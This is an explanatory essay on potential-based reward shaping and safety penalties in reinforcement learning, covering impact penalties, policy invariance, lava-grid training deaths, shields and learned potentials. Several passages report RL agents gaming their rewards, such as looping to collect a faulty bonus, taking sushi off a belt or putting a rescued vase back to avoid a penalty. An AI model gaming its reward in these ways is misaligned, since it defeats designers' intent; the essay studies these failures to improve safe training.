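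Krakovna and colleagues write an impact penalty as λ times a measure of deviation from a baseline state, subtracted from the reward at every step. One of their baselines is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a room where only the agent moves, this is the starting state.

Suppose the deviation is 1 while a box is out of place and 0 otherwise. Leaving the box alone for ever incurs no penalty, but pushing it out and back for ever incurs a total discounted penalty of about 5.26λ, so this penalty fails the test too. In a room where other things move, the baseline also changes over time, and a loop is closed only when both the actual world and the baseline have returned to their starting states.

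Unlike a potential-based term, this penalty is not cancelled by later steps. If the deviation at the fork is 1 once the vase is broken, the short route loses λ on each of its two moves, a discounted total of 1.9λ. With λ = 1, its return falls to 7.1, just below the long route's 7.29.

Many safety terms are only partly potential-based. Jenner and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions, any reward term is the sum of a potential difference and a remainder. The remainder is the smallest term, measured by a weighted sum of squares, that differs from the original only by potential-based shaping. It alone determines how the safety term changes a fully trained agent's behaviour.

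### Terms that are harmless in one task

A designer who knows the task isn't limited to potentials. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave the set of optimal policies unchanged in one given MDP. The new reward R' has this property if there is a function Ψ(s) such that, for every state and action,

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ is the optimal value function under the new reward. The condition requires every action that was optimal to remain so, and every other action to fall short, but it doesn't matter by how much. The designer can therefore add penalties of any size to actions that an optimal policy already avoids.

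If the vase stood on the long route, for instance, the agent would already prefer the short route. A penalty of 3 or 3,000 for breaking the vase would then not change the optimal policy, although neither penalty is potential-based. With the vase back on the short route, a penalty of 1 also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because 9 − 1 = 8 is still more than 7.29. The wider class therefore includes penalties for harm the agent had no reason to cause and penalties too small to outweigh the benefit of causing harm. By definition, no penalty in this class makes a fully trained agent give up the harmful route.

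A penalty that doesn't change the agent's behaviour now may still be useful if the environment changes. Suppose the vase is on the longer route, and building work then lengthens the clean route from two moves to six, reducing its return to 5.90. Under the task reward alone, the agent would switch to the route with the vase, which returns 7.29. A penalty of 3 on the first move of that route, where the vase breaks, lowers its return to 4.29, so the agent stays on the clean route. A potential-based term would not affect the agent's choice of route before or after the building work.

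The dependence on one task can also cause harm. Suppose crossing a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. A designer could subtract 9 from the reward when the vase falls and add 1 when it doesn't. The average change is 0, so every Q-value stays the same. If the floor gets wet and the chance rises to 50%, each crossing lowers the reward by 4 on average, and the agent may stop crossing the room. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for every state and action, rewards rearranged in this way could make any policy optimal. Moving an agent from a training simulator to the real world is a change of this kind.

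Researchers have also found more general ways to add reward terms without changing the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma describes one called generalized reward matching, in which the added reward may depend on everything the agent has done so far in the episode, provided that every unit added is subtracted again before the episode ends. A safety term in this form therefore still cancels out over the episode, though the timing is more flexible.

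Another method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, uses the learner's value estimates to correct the added reward whenever that reward would change which action is best. With accurate estimates and a penalty of 3 on the vase, the correction would add back at least 1.29, enough to keep the long route from becoming better than the short one.

### Breaking ties

Policy invariance requires the set of optimal policies to stay the same. A designer might accept a weaker condition, that every policy optimal with the safety term is also optimal without it. The trained agent then loses no task return, but the safety term can still affect which of the policies with equal task return it learns.

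If the clean route at the fork also took two moves, both routes would return 9, and whether the agent broke the vase would depend on chance in training. A potential-based term would leave the routes tied, but a penalty of 0.01 for breaking the vase would reduce that route's return to 8.99 and make the clean route, which would still return 9, the only optimal one.

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents on a tie like this. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone, though nothing in its reward favoured doing so. It scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 means leaving the dish and 0 means taking it. Penalties with an inaction baseline brought the score close to 1.

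A penalty can also break the tie the wrong way. Two of the deviation measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, reduced the score to 0 when the baseline was the starting state. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent avoided the penalty by taking the dish away. The weights were chosen for performance, with no attempt to keep them small, but in an exact tie any positive weight ranks the two routes in the same order.

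The penalty leaves task return unchanged only if it is too small to outweigh the gap in return between the best policies and the next best. That gap can be tiny: in the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a 15-step path and a 17-step detour differed in return by less than 0.02. At that discount, a penalty on every step can total as much as 100 times its per-step size, so it would have to stay below about 0.0002 per step. Few learners estimate returns accurately enough to detect a difference that small.

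Exact ties are also uncommon when rewards are discounted, since a single extra step is enough to break one. A tie-breaking penalty prevents only harm that the agent can avoid without doing worse at the task. It wouldn't protect the vase in the standard example, because going round the vase takes longer.

### Agents that stop short of the optimum

The guarantee concerns optimal policies, and most trained agents never quite reach one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls it a fixed-point statement, meaning that it describes where learning ends up if it converges, not how quickly it gets there. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, so a potential-based safety term may well change what an imperfectly trained agent does.

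For example, suppose a Q-learning agent at the fork starts with all its estimates at zero, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and replaces the old estimate completely at each update. The potential is −3 while the vase is broken and 0 at the end. In its first episode the agent happens to take the short route. Breaking the vase earns −2.7, so that becomes the estimate for the short route. The next move earns 10 + 3 = 13, but the agent stores this under the square beyond the vase, so the estimate at the fork doesn't yet reflect it.

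In the next episode the long route has the higher estimate, still 0, so the agent takes it. The agent keeps taking it, which leaves the vase intact, and the route's estimate climbs to 7.29. If the agent ever tries the short route again, that route's estimate becomes −2.7 + 0.9 × 13 = 9, and the agent breaks the vase in every later episode. The potential therefore makes the agent appear to have learned to protect the vase, but only until further exploration corrects its estimates.

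Other agents are designed to act suboptimally, choosing at random but favouring better actions. In one standard model, the Boltzmann-rational policy, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its advantage. With the scale factor in the exponent set to 1, such an agent at the fork breaks the vase about 85% of the time. A potential can't change this figure, because it leaves every advantage unchanged. A plain penalty of 1 reduces the harm by lowering the figure to 67%, even though the penalty is too small to change the optimal policy.

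Experiments confirm that potentials can change the policy an agent learns, sometimes for the worse. *RECREG* (2026) added two kinds of potential-based shaping to methods for safe reinforcement learning. In one method, automatically generated potentials made training slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. In another, which weighs reward against a safety cost, they led the agent to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. The second kind of shaping, based on cycles, improved both safety and task performance in this second method. The theorem doesn't predict such effects, but a designer can measure them in a particular set-up.

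### Where the penalty belongs

Unless safe and harmful behaviour tie under the task reward, a potential-based safety term cannot change which of them is optimal. If the task reward ranks harmful behaviour first, that behaviour remains optimal after the designer adds the term. The term is needed only to help the agent learn when the task reward already ranks safe behaviour first.

In another task from Krakovna and colleagues, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. An agent with no penalty took that path and scored 0. Adding potential-based shaping would have left the same path optimal.

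In the other example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The task reward already favours the right behaviour, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1. Several penalties with an inaction baseline lowered the score to 0. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so these penalties counted an intact vase as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A safety term with the invariance guarantee could not have made that the best policy, so the guarantee protects a correct task reward from a badly designed safety term.

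The guarantee can also protect safe behaviour at the fork if the designer corrects the task reward first. With the plain penalty of 3 included in the task reward, the short route returns 6 and the long route returns 7.29, so the long route is optimal. The designer can then add any potential as a hint, and even a bad one will leave the long route ahead by 1.29. Someone still has to decide how large the penalty for breaking a vase should be, because the potential can't supply it. If they set it at 1 instead of 3, the agent will break the vase.

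## Using potentials to reduce harm during training

If the task reward ranks safe behaviour first, a fully trained agent will behave safely, but it can still do harm while it learns. The guarantee fixes the discounted total of the shaping rewards over an episode, but the designer can choose when the agent receives them. That timing affects how a partly trained agent behaves. At the fork with the vase, a simple learner avoided the harmful route for a while because the shaping term penalised that route immediately and cancelled the penalty one move later.

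A designer might try to reduce harm during training with a potential that penalizes the agent for approaching a danger. Bahrpeyma cautions that potential-based shaping preserves the intended optimum but does not make training stable. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured deaths during training and found a higher early death rate with every potential they tried than with none.

### Deaths in the lava grid

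Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents, ten for each of 16 combinations of task, view and reward. They preregistered the conditions, measures and main statistical tests of each experiment. They trained all the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps, using the same settings throughout.

Both tasks use a 9-by-9 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, separated by a line with a single gap. The line is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and the map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. If it reaches the goal after n steps, it earns 1 − 0.9n/324. Otherwise the episode ends after 324 steps or at the first step into lava.

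The shortest-path potential was −b/B, where b is the number of steps to the goal around walls and lava, and B is that number at the start. The straight-line potential used straight-line distances, which ignore obstacles. Both were −1 at the start and rose towards 0 near the goal. A third potential was the same as the straight-line one, but 0.118 lower on squares next to lava. All three were zero at the goal and in the lava. Another group received the faulty bonus described earlier, which doesn't penalize the agent for moving away from the goal.

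These are the results for the lava task. "Early deaths" is the share of episodes in the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps that ended in lava. "Learning score" is the area under the success-rate curve over training, so an agent that succeeded from the start would score 1.

| Added term | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view | Learning score, 7×7 view | Final success, 7×7 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
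| None | 0.225 | 0.187 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Straight-line potential, lower next to lava | 0.563 | not run | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Faulty bonus | 0.077 | not run | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shortest-path potential improved learning, as shaping is meant to. It raised the learning score by 0.27 with the larger view, which is borderline after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0499), and by 0.35 with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential didn't detectably help with either view. But even the shortest-path potential came with more early deaths, and with the smaller view it more than doubled their share.

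Khabibullaev and Dandekar call the death rates exploratory because they were not among the pre-registered comparisons, but some of the differences are large. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential added 0.39 to the share of early deaths (95% interval 0.30 to 0.48). The figures are shares of episodes, not counts of deaths. Episodes that end in lava tend to be short, so more of them fit into 500,000 steps, and estimating the cost of broken robots would also require the deaths per step.

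The shortest-path potential sped up learning but didn't prevent deaths, because the unshaped agents mostly stopped dying without it. With the larger view, 61% of their episodes ended in lava during the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. By the end of training they died in about 2% of episodes and ran out of time in 22%, usually without having crossed the lava line. They had learned to avoid lava but still often failed to find the gap, which is what the potential helps with.

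The agents with the lowest death rate in the table did not learn the task. The faulty bonus rewarded them for moving back and forth, and an agent that does this on safe squares rarely touches lava. A low death rate during training therefore means little unless the success rate is reported with it.

### Why a step into lava earned a bonus

Policy invariance requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. The last move from a state s therefore earns a shaping reward of γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s). If Φ(s) is negative, this reward is a bonus, and the agent gets it whether it dies or succeeds.

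Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so a step into lava earns +0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Under the shortest-path potential, with 6 of 12 steps left, a step into lava earns 0.5 and the best step towards the goal earns 0.09.

Over the whole episode, the agent still does better to reach the goal than to end in lava. The discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) = 1 either way, and the task reward is higher at the goal. But an agent that has never reached the goal has no experience of that reward, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths while the policy was still close to random.

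The effect should fade as training goes on. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state, and makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. Suppose the agent is halfway to the goal and can't yet reach it, so the true value of its state under the task reward is about 0. If the critic's estimates also start at 0, stepping into lava looks 0.5 better than expected, and stepping forward looks only 0.12 better.

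Once the critic has learned the shaped values, its estimate for the same square is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. Stepping into lava then earns 0.5, exactly as the critic predicts. Stepping forward earns 0.12 and leads to a square worth 0.38, for a total of 0.5 after discounting. Neither move looks better than the other, just as under the task reward alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that, in general, a critic equal to V − Φ removes the effect of shaping from the comparison. The removal is only approximate if the training code rescales the rewards, as theirs did.

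In their experiment, the critic had to learn this from a small patch of the grid, but the potential depends on the agent's position on the full map. A smaller patch makes this harder. That may be why the shortest-path potential led to more lost lives with the 5×5 view, but they didn't test this explanation.

The straight-line potential was probably so much deadlier than the shortest-path one because it rewards walking towards the goal even when lava lies in between, while the shortest-path potential rewards heading for the gap. The bonus for dying doesn't explain the difference, because both potentials give roughly the same reward for a step into lava. If anything, the shortest-path potential gives more, since a square in a dead end can be further from the goal than the start is.

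*Reward Machines* (2020) had already described the sign problem in another setting. An agent must fetch a coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations, and either a delivery or a breakage ends the episode. Delivery earns 1, and γ is 0.9. An automatic method set the potential to −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards, so breaking a decoration earns 0.9 without the coffee and 1.0 with it. Giving good and bad endings different potentials would have fixed this but broken the invariance guarantee.

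### Marking the danger squares

The third potential in the lava grid was meant as a warning, and it had no detectable effect on learning. The learning score changed by +0.02 (p = 1.0), but the interval, from −0.29 to +0.32, is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The share of early deaths was slightly higher, at 0.563 compared with 0.533.

A warning in this form is weak, apparently because the agent recovers the penalty even when it dies. Moving onto a square next to lava reduces the agent's reward by an extra 0.117, and moving off it adds back 0.118, whether the agent
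steps to safety or into the lava. Halfway to the goal, the bonus for dying therefore rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. The designer has lowered the potential at the edge of the lava, but the potential of the lava itself must stay at zero, so stepping into it now produces a larger increase in potential.

As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, the gap lies in the same line as the lava, so an agent heading for the gap also receives the penalty for approaching the lava.

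Whatever the potential, the discounted shaping rewards on every path from the start into lava add up to −Φ(s₀), so a designer who penalizes the approach more must penalize less, or reward more, somewhere else on the path.

### Rewards for standing still

A negative potential has another side effect. The shaping reward for an ordinary move splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

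The first part measures progress, while the second is positive whenever Φ is negative, whether or not the agent makes progress. With the shortest-path potential and γ = 0.99, an agent that turns on the spot at the start earns 0.01 per step. Over all 324 steps, that adds up to 3.24 before discounting, whereas the second part adds only about 0.1 to a successful 20-step episode. The discounted totals are still almost equal, as the guarantee requires, but PPO learns from individual rewards and sums over short stretches.

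This seemed to explain some failures in the wall task. With the 5×5 view, 3 of the 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops until time ran out. In those runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

To test the explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings. With the potential at 1 − b/B, standing still on most squares brings a small penalty instead of a small reward. Two of 10 agents still never learned the task, which all 10 unshaped agents had learned, and the rate of looping didn't fall. The reward for standing still can't be the whole cause, and the loops remain unexplained.

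The shift also reduced the reward for reaching the goal. When the shortest path is 12 steps, the last step now carries a shaping reward of −11/12, or about −0.92. The task reward for reaching the goal in n steps is 1 − 0.9n/324, which is less than 11/12 when n is more than 30. Early in training, an agent that reached the goal by chance after more than 30 steps therefore received a negative total reward for the last step. After 500,000 steps, 5 of the 10 agents were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with 3 of 10 without the shift.

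These side effects are small compared with the effect of the faulty bonus, which failed in all 20 runs across the two tasks because agents could collect it on every lap of a loop. Both groups of agents had the same information about distance, but in episodes that timed out, those with the faulty bonus collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses before discounting, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the straight-line potential.

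### Shifts and starting values

Adding a constant to a potential does not change how it ranks ordinary states, but it can determine whether the agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko traced this to a mismatch between the rewards and the learner's starting estimates. If every Q-value starts at Q₀ and an ordinary move earns a task reward of r, the shift that removes the mismatch adds b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to the reward for every ordinary move.

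Tests in a 25-by-25 grid with no reward before the goal used a potential that was a perfect guide to the goal. They combined starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with different shifts. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With γ = 0.95, the matching shifts were −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per move, so a mismatch of a twentieth of the goal reward was enough to keep the agent from learning the best policy in that time.

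The part of their analysis that matters for safety concerns the endings, where the shift can't apply because the potential has to be zero. Take a task with no reward except at the goal, and a learner whose estimates start at 0. The goal reward minus Φ(s) has to be positive for the step into the goal to look attractive, and −Φ(s) has to be negative for the step into any other ending to look unattractive. The potential therefore has to stay above 0 and below the goal reward. Both main potentials in the lava grid broke the lower limit.

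Their Cart Pole experiment shows how much this can matter. In this standard problem, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 per step, and the episode ends in failure if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track, much as with Randløv's bicycle. The potential was highest when the pole was upright. Shaping helped the agents learn a better policy faster when b was zero or negative, but their performance stayed close to zero when b was positive.

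This is probably because, with γ = 0.99, a shift of b = 1 lowers every ordinary potential by 100, so dropping the pole earns a large immediate bonus. The same shift gave the best policies in Mountain Car because episodes there end only in success or at the time limit, so a bonus for finishing does no harm.

The starting values can also counteract a potential with the wrong sign. In its grid experiments, *Reward Machines* set every Q-value to 2 at the start and corrected estimates by half the error. Under those settings, an agent that breaks a decoration for a reward of 0.9 lowers its estimate for that action from 2 to 1.45. Waiting would give it 0.09 plus the discounted value of 2, lowering that estimate only to about 1.95, so the agent learns to avoid the decoration. If the values had started at 0, the estimate for breaking it would have risen to 0.45 and the one for waiting to only 0.045.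 A designer who copies the potential without the starting values may therefore get the opposite behaviour. This remedy is also hard to apply to a neural network, because its initial estimates vary from run to run and its estimates for unvisited states shift during training.

### Choosing the sign and offset near a hazard

Potentials can be used to reduce harm during training by making the potential lower after a harmful action than before it. How to do this depends on whether the harm ends the episode.

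If it doesn't, the designer can set the harmed state's potential directly, and a negative value is right, as with the −3 for a broken vase.

If the harm ends the episode, the potential after it is fixed at zero, so shaping penalizes the harm only when the states around the hazard have potentials above zero. The constant added to the potential must be large enough to raise the lowest of these above zero. In the lava grid, adding 1 to the shortest-path potential makes it zero at the start, which is 12 steps from the goal. A dead-end square 18 steps from the goal would then have a potential of 1 − 18/12 = −0.5, and stepping into lava from there would still earn a bonus.

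The goal reward sets the upper limit on the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a goal reward of 1 and keep the potential between 0 and 0.9, with zero at the end of an episode. They chose this range so that reaching the goal would always earn a positive reward, but it also means that any other ending brings a penalty.

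For the lava grid, a potential of 0.5 − b/40 would meet both limits. It would range from 0.05 in the furthest dead end to 0.475 next to the goal. Halfway along the path, a step into lava would carry a penalty of 0.35. The last step to the goal would earn a positive reward for any agent that arrived within about 189 steps, compared with 30 under the shift that Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried. The hint would be weaker, because a step forward would earn only 0.02 to 0.025. They ran their shifted potential only in the wall task, so nobody has yet shown that a positive potential would have prevented deaths in the lava.

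When no potential can satisfy both limits, for instance because the goal reward is tiny, the designer can put a plain penalty on the harmful ending. If the best policy never enters the lava, a penalty of any size there leaves that policy optimal, as the previous section explained. A penalty of 1 would have changed the reward for stepping into lava from +0.5 to −0.5. The designer needs to know the task to rely on this, because if the agent sometimes slips, a large penalty could make it take a longer route or avoid the gap altogether.

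Another option is to give the lava the same potential as the squares around it, much as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* leaves final potentials in place to speed up learning. Halfway along the path, the shaping reward for stepping into lava would then be 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005 instead of 0.5. The designer gives up the general guarantee here too.

### Leaving prevention to a shield

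An agent learns nothing from a penalty for entering lava until it has entered lava. If even the first few accidents are unacceptable, something other than the reward has to prevent them. One option is a shield, a separate program that blocks any action that could break a given rule. A shield works from the first step of training, provided the designer has a correct model of which actions can lead to violations.

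The usual drawback is slower learning. Rules often add steps between the agent and its reward, which makes the reward sparser. A potential can make up for this, and den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, in *Planning for Potential* (2022), designed one for the purpose. They translate a rule book into formal logic and then into an automaton, a map of the stages that a rule-abiding agent passes through. Combined with a simple model of the environment, this gives Δ(p), the number of steps from each stage p to the goal. The potential is

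Φ(p) = c(Δ(p₀) − Δ(p))

where p₀ is the first stage and c is a positive constant. Suppose a car has to open a gate before it may drive out of a car park. Opening the gate earns nothing under the task reward, but it brings the car one stage closer to the exit, so with the potential it earns γc.

Den Hengst and colleagues tested the method in a small grid and on a chatbot that recommends banking products under real regulations. The shielded agent without the potential never learned the chatbot task. With the potential, shielded agents did about as well as agents with no rules to follow, and they conclude that the method cancels the performance loss from being safe. Deliberately setting c too high or too low had little effect on the final result.

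Because the shield prevents violations, a poor potential can waste training time but can't cause a forbidden action. When Den Hengst and colleagues trained chatbots with the potential but no shield, all of the chatbots broke the rules. The shield and the potentials are less separate in *RECREG*, where the shield may depend on a learned backup policy and the potentials shape the cost that this policy learns from.

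## Potentials that change or are learned during training

In the examples so far, the designer chose the potential before training and kept it fixed. Revising it can help because the designer's first guess about which states are dangerous may be wrong, and after some training the agent's own value estimates may be a better guide than anything the designer specified.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that existing proofs, including the original, assumed a fixed potential for each state. They extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning, as long as each revision enters the formula in the right place.

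### Where a revision has to enter

Write Φ_k for the version of the potential in force at step k. The dynamic form is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s)

The program scores each state with the version in force when the agent arrives there, and uses that same version when the agent leaves. The discounted shaping rewards for the first three moves are

γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)

γ²Φ₂(s₂) − γΦ₁(s₁)

γ³Φ₃(s₃) − γ²Φ₂(s₂)

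Each intermediate state appears twice with the same version of the potential, so the terms cancel as before and leave γ^T Φ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀). Bahrpeyma explains that the first of these terms vanishes in an endless run if a single bound on the potential holds for every state and every version. In an episode that ends, the final potential has to be zero for that term to vanish.

The easy mistake is to use the current version of the potential for both ends of a move. At the fork with the vase, suppose the task reward already includes a plain penalty of 3 for breaking the vase, so the short route returns 6 and the long one 7.29. The designer adds a potential of −1 for a broken vase as a hint. Whenever a vase breaks, the program checks the damage and lowers that potential to −3.

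In the dynamic form, the move that breaks the vase earns 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 and the next move earns 3, which is discounted to 2.7 at the start, so the total is 0. If the program instead uses a single version of the potential for the states before and after each move, it scores the first move with the old potential, for 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the second with the new one, for 3. The total is then −0.9 + 2.7 = 1.8. Making the warning stricter has raised the short route's return to 7.8, which leads the agent to break the vase.

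In general, a revision made while the agent is in state s_k leaves a remainder equal to the old potential of s_k minus the new one, all multiplied by γ^k. A single revision during training distorts only one episode, but revisions that recur at the same point in every episode, as they do here, do lasting damage. A program can avoid the remainder by storing the potential it computed when the agent arrived in a state and subtracting that same value when the agent leaves, or by revising the potential only between episodes.

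Setting the learner's initial values also cannot reproduce the effect of a changing potential. Suppose the potential of the corridor's near square rises from 1 to 3 during training. The shaped learner then receives 2.7 for its next step from far to near. A learner that was given the potential as initial values still has a 1 in its table, discounted to 0.9 one step earlier, because the table was filled in before the potential changed. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence fails for such potentials, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

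### What the potential depends on

The dynamic theorem applies to a task whose states contain everything the potential depends on. Bahrpeyma works through what that requires in different cases.

| The potential depends on | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The step count | A hint that weakens on a fixed schedule | The guarantee, with the step count as part of the state |
| A summary that can be updated one step at a time | Visit counts, or a belief about something hidden | The guarantee, with the summary as part of the state |
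| The learner's own parameters | The agent's current value estimates | A claim about learner and environment together, but not about the original task |
| The whole history, with no such summary | A trainer's reaction to everything so far | A claim about histories |
| Information that arrived later | An old move with only its arrival term recomputed | Nothing, because the terms no longer cancel |

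The third case covers many modern methods. If the potential is the output of a network that is still learning, the same action in the same state can earn different rewards at different points in training. There is therefore no single shaped task over the original states whose optimal policies could be compared with those of the original task. Correct pairing still prevents the agent from gaining from revisions over a run, because whatever a revision adds when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. But Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in the original task "does not follow and should not be claimed".

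Bahrpeyma also reports a weaker result for potentials that depend on the agent's history. If the potential is bounded and only rises over training, the policy's task return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum. Such a potential has limited room to rise, so the remaining increases eventually become too small to matter.

The last row of the table concerns learners that store old moves and train on them again. Recomputing the potential at both ends of a stored move with the current function is sound in a limited sense, because it amounts to ordinary shaping with that function. But each revision of the potential changes the shaped task slightly, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the learner learns as the task changes.

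A potential over the stages of a plan, like the one den Hengst and colleagues built from a rule book, is static even though its value changes as the agent advances, because the function that assigns a value to each stage stays fixed. The invariance guarantee for static potentials applies once the stage is part of the state.

### When the environment drifts

The shaping terms cancel over any sequence of states the agent visits, whatever caused the agent to visit them. If a door jams halfway through training, shaping still adds −Φ₀(s₀) to the return of every policy, so it doesn't change how the task reward ranks policies in the changed environment.

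That ranking may have become less safe, as in the earlier example where building work lengthened the clean route and made the route with the vase the better one. Even if the designer notices the change and revises the potential to mark the new danger, the revision can't stop a trained agent from breaking the vase.

A fixed potential can also slow the agent's recovery after the goal changes. If the goal in the corridor moves to the opposite end, the old potential rewards steps in the wrong direction, which misleads the agent until it has learned enough to outweigh those rewards.

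### A conversion that didn't work

Advice rarely comes as a potential. A trainer may find it easier to reward every step to the right than to assign a value to every square. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and three colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method meant to accept any such bonus without changing the optimal policies. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the method can change them.

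Call the bonus B(s, a). The learner keeps a second table, Φ(s, a), which it trains in the same way as its Q-values but with −B as the reward. It then builds the shaping term from successive versions of Φ in the dynamic form. Once the table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

which rearranges to γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a). The agent ends up receiving the original bonus. This is what makes the method useful, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because some bonuses do change the optimum and writing them differently can't make them harmless.

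The argument for invariance was that the learned Q-values differ from the true ones by the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), which is zero if the table of potentials starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues recalculated this difference and found that at time t it is the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), so the initial potential is correct only for the first action of the run. Since Φ_t depends on the action, it can change which action has the highest learned Q-value in a state.

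They tested this in a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3. Reaching the goal earned 1, and deliberately bad advice added 1 for every move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, entering the goal returns 1, while stepping back and forth forever returns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help.

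The correction, which look-ahead advice also needs, is to add Φ_t(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action. Agents with this correction found the optimal policy despite the bad adviser, but with a good adviser they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice pushes Φ further and further below zero. The value the agent adds back is then more negative than the one used to compute the reward, which makes the recommended actions look worse.

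### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and keeps the advice in the separate table Φ, again trained on −B. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent acts on the task reward alone.

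PIES agents found the optimal policy with the bad adviser and learned slightly faster with the good one. Good advice sped up learning more clearly in a 20-by-20 grid and on a pole-balancing task. Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to each case, so that the advice faded out over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't yet know whether the advice is good has to guess the value of C.

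### Paying the bonus back

Another family of methods grew out of intrinsic motivation, which gives an agent bonuses for curiosity. A bonus might reward the agent for reaching squares it has rarely visited or seeing things it can't predict. These bonuses help when the task reward is sparse, but an agent can also keep pursuing them instead of the task. In one well-known case, an agent rewarded for unpredictable sights stayed in front of a screen showing random images.

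Forbes and colleagues proposed potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) in 2024. The agent collects its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last of the episode's N moves. In place of a bonus, that move then carries the repayment

−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

The divisions undo the discounting, so the bonuses and the amount subtracted to offset them add up to zero over the episode. The potential Φ is the negative of the remaining bonus return. The program doesn't need to compute Φ, because the differences between its successive values are the bonuses.

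The method requires episodes that end. Each bonus must also depend only on what the agent has done so far in the episode. This rules out "empowerment" bonuses, which reward states according to how much influence the agent's future actions will have there.

In generalized reward matching, which covers every optimality-preserving term of this potential-based kind, the designer chooses when to offset the added reward. Forbes and colleagues tested offsetting it after 1 step, after 10 steps and at the end of the episode.

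The main test was a grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal worth 1. The agent received a bonus of α/n on its nth visit to a square in an episode. This bonus can reward the agent for delaying. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step next to the goal reduces the goal's discounted value by 0.005. With α = 0.025, an agent on its third visit to that square gains 0.025/4 ≈ 0.006 by staying for a fourth.

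The table gives results for these settings. An episode lasts at most 640 steps, and shorter is better. "Centred" means the program first subtracts the running average of past bonuses.

| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Mean episode length |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 634.8 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
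| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the plain bonus, the agent reached the goal but took more steps than it needed, and deducting the bonus later reduced this delay. The three deduction schedules have the same optimal policies in theory, but the agent took 51 steps when the deduction came at the end and about 38 with the other two schedules. Without centring, the agent with the deduction at the end learned nothing. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a large deduction on the final move teaches the agent that ending an episode is bad, even though reaching the goal ends it. The figures seem to come from one training run per method, with 16 copies of the environment in parallel, so small differences may not mean much.

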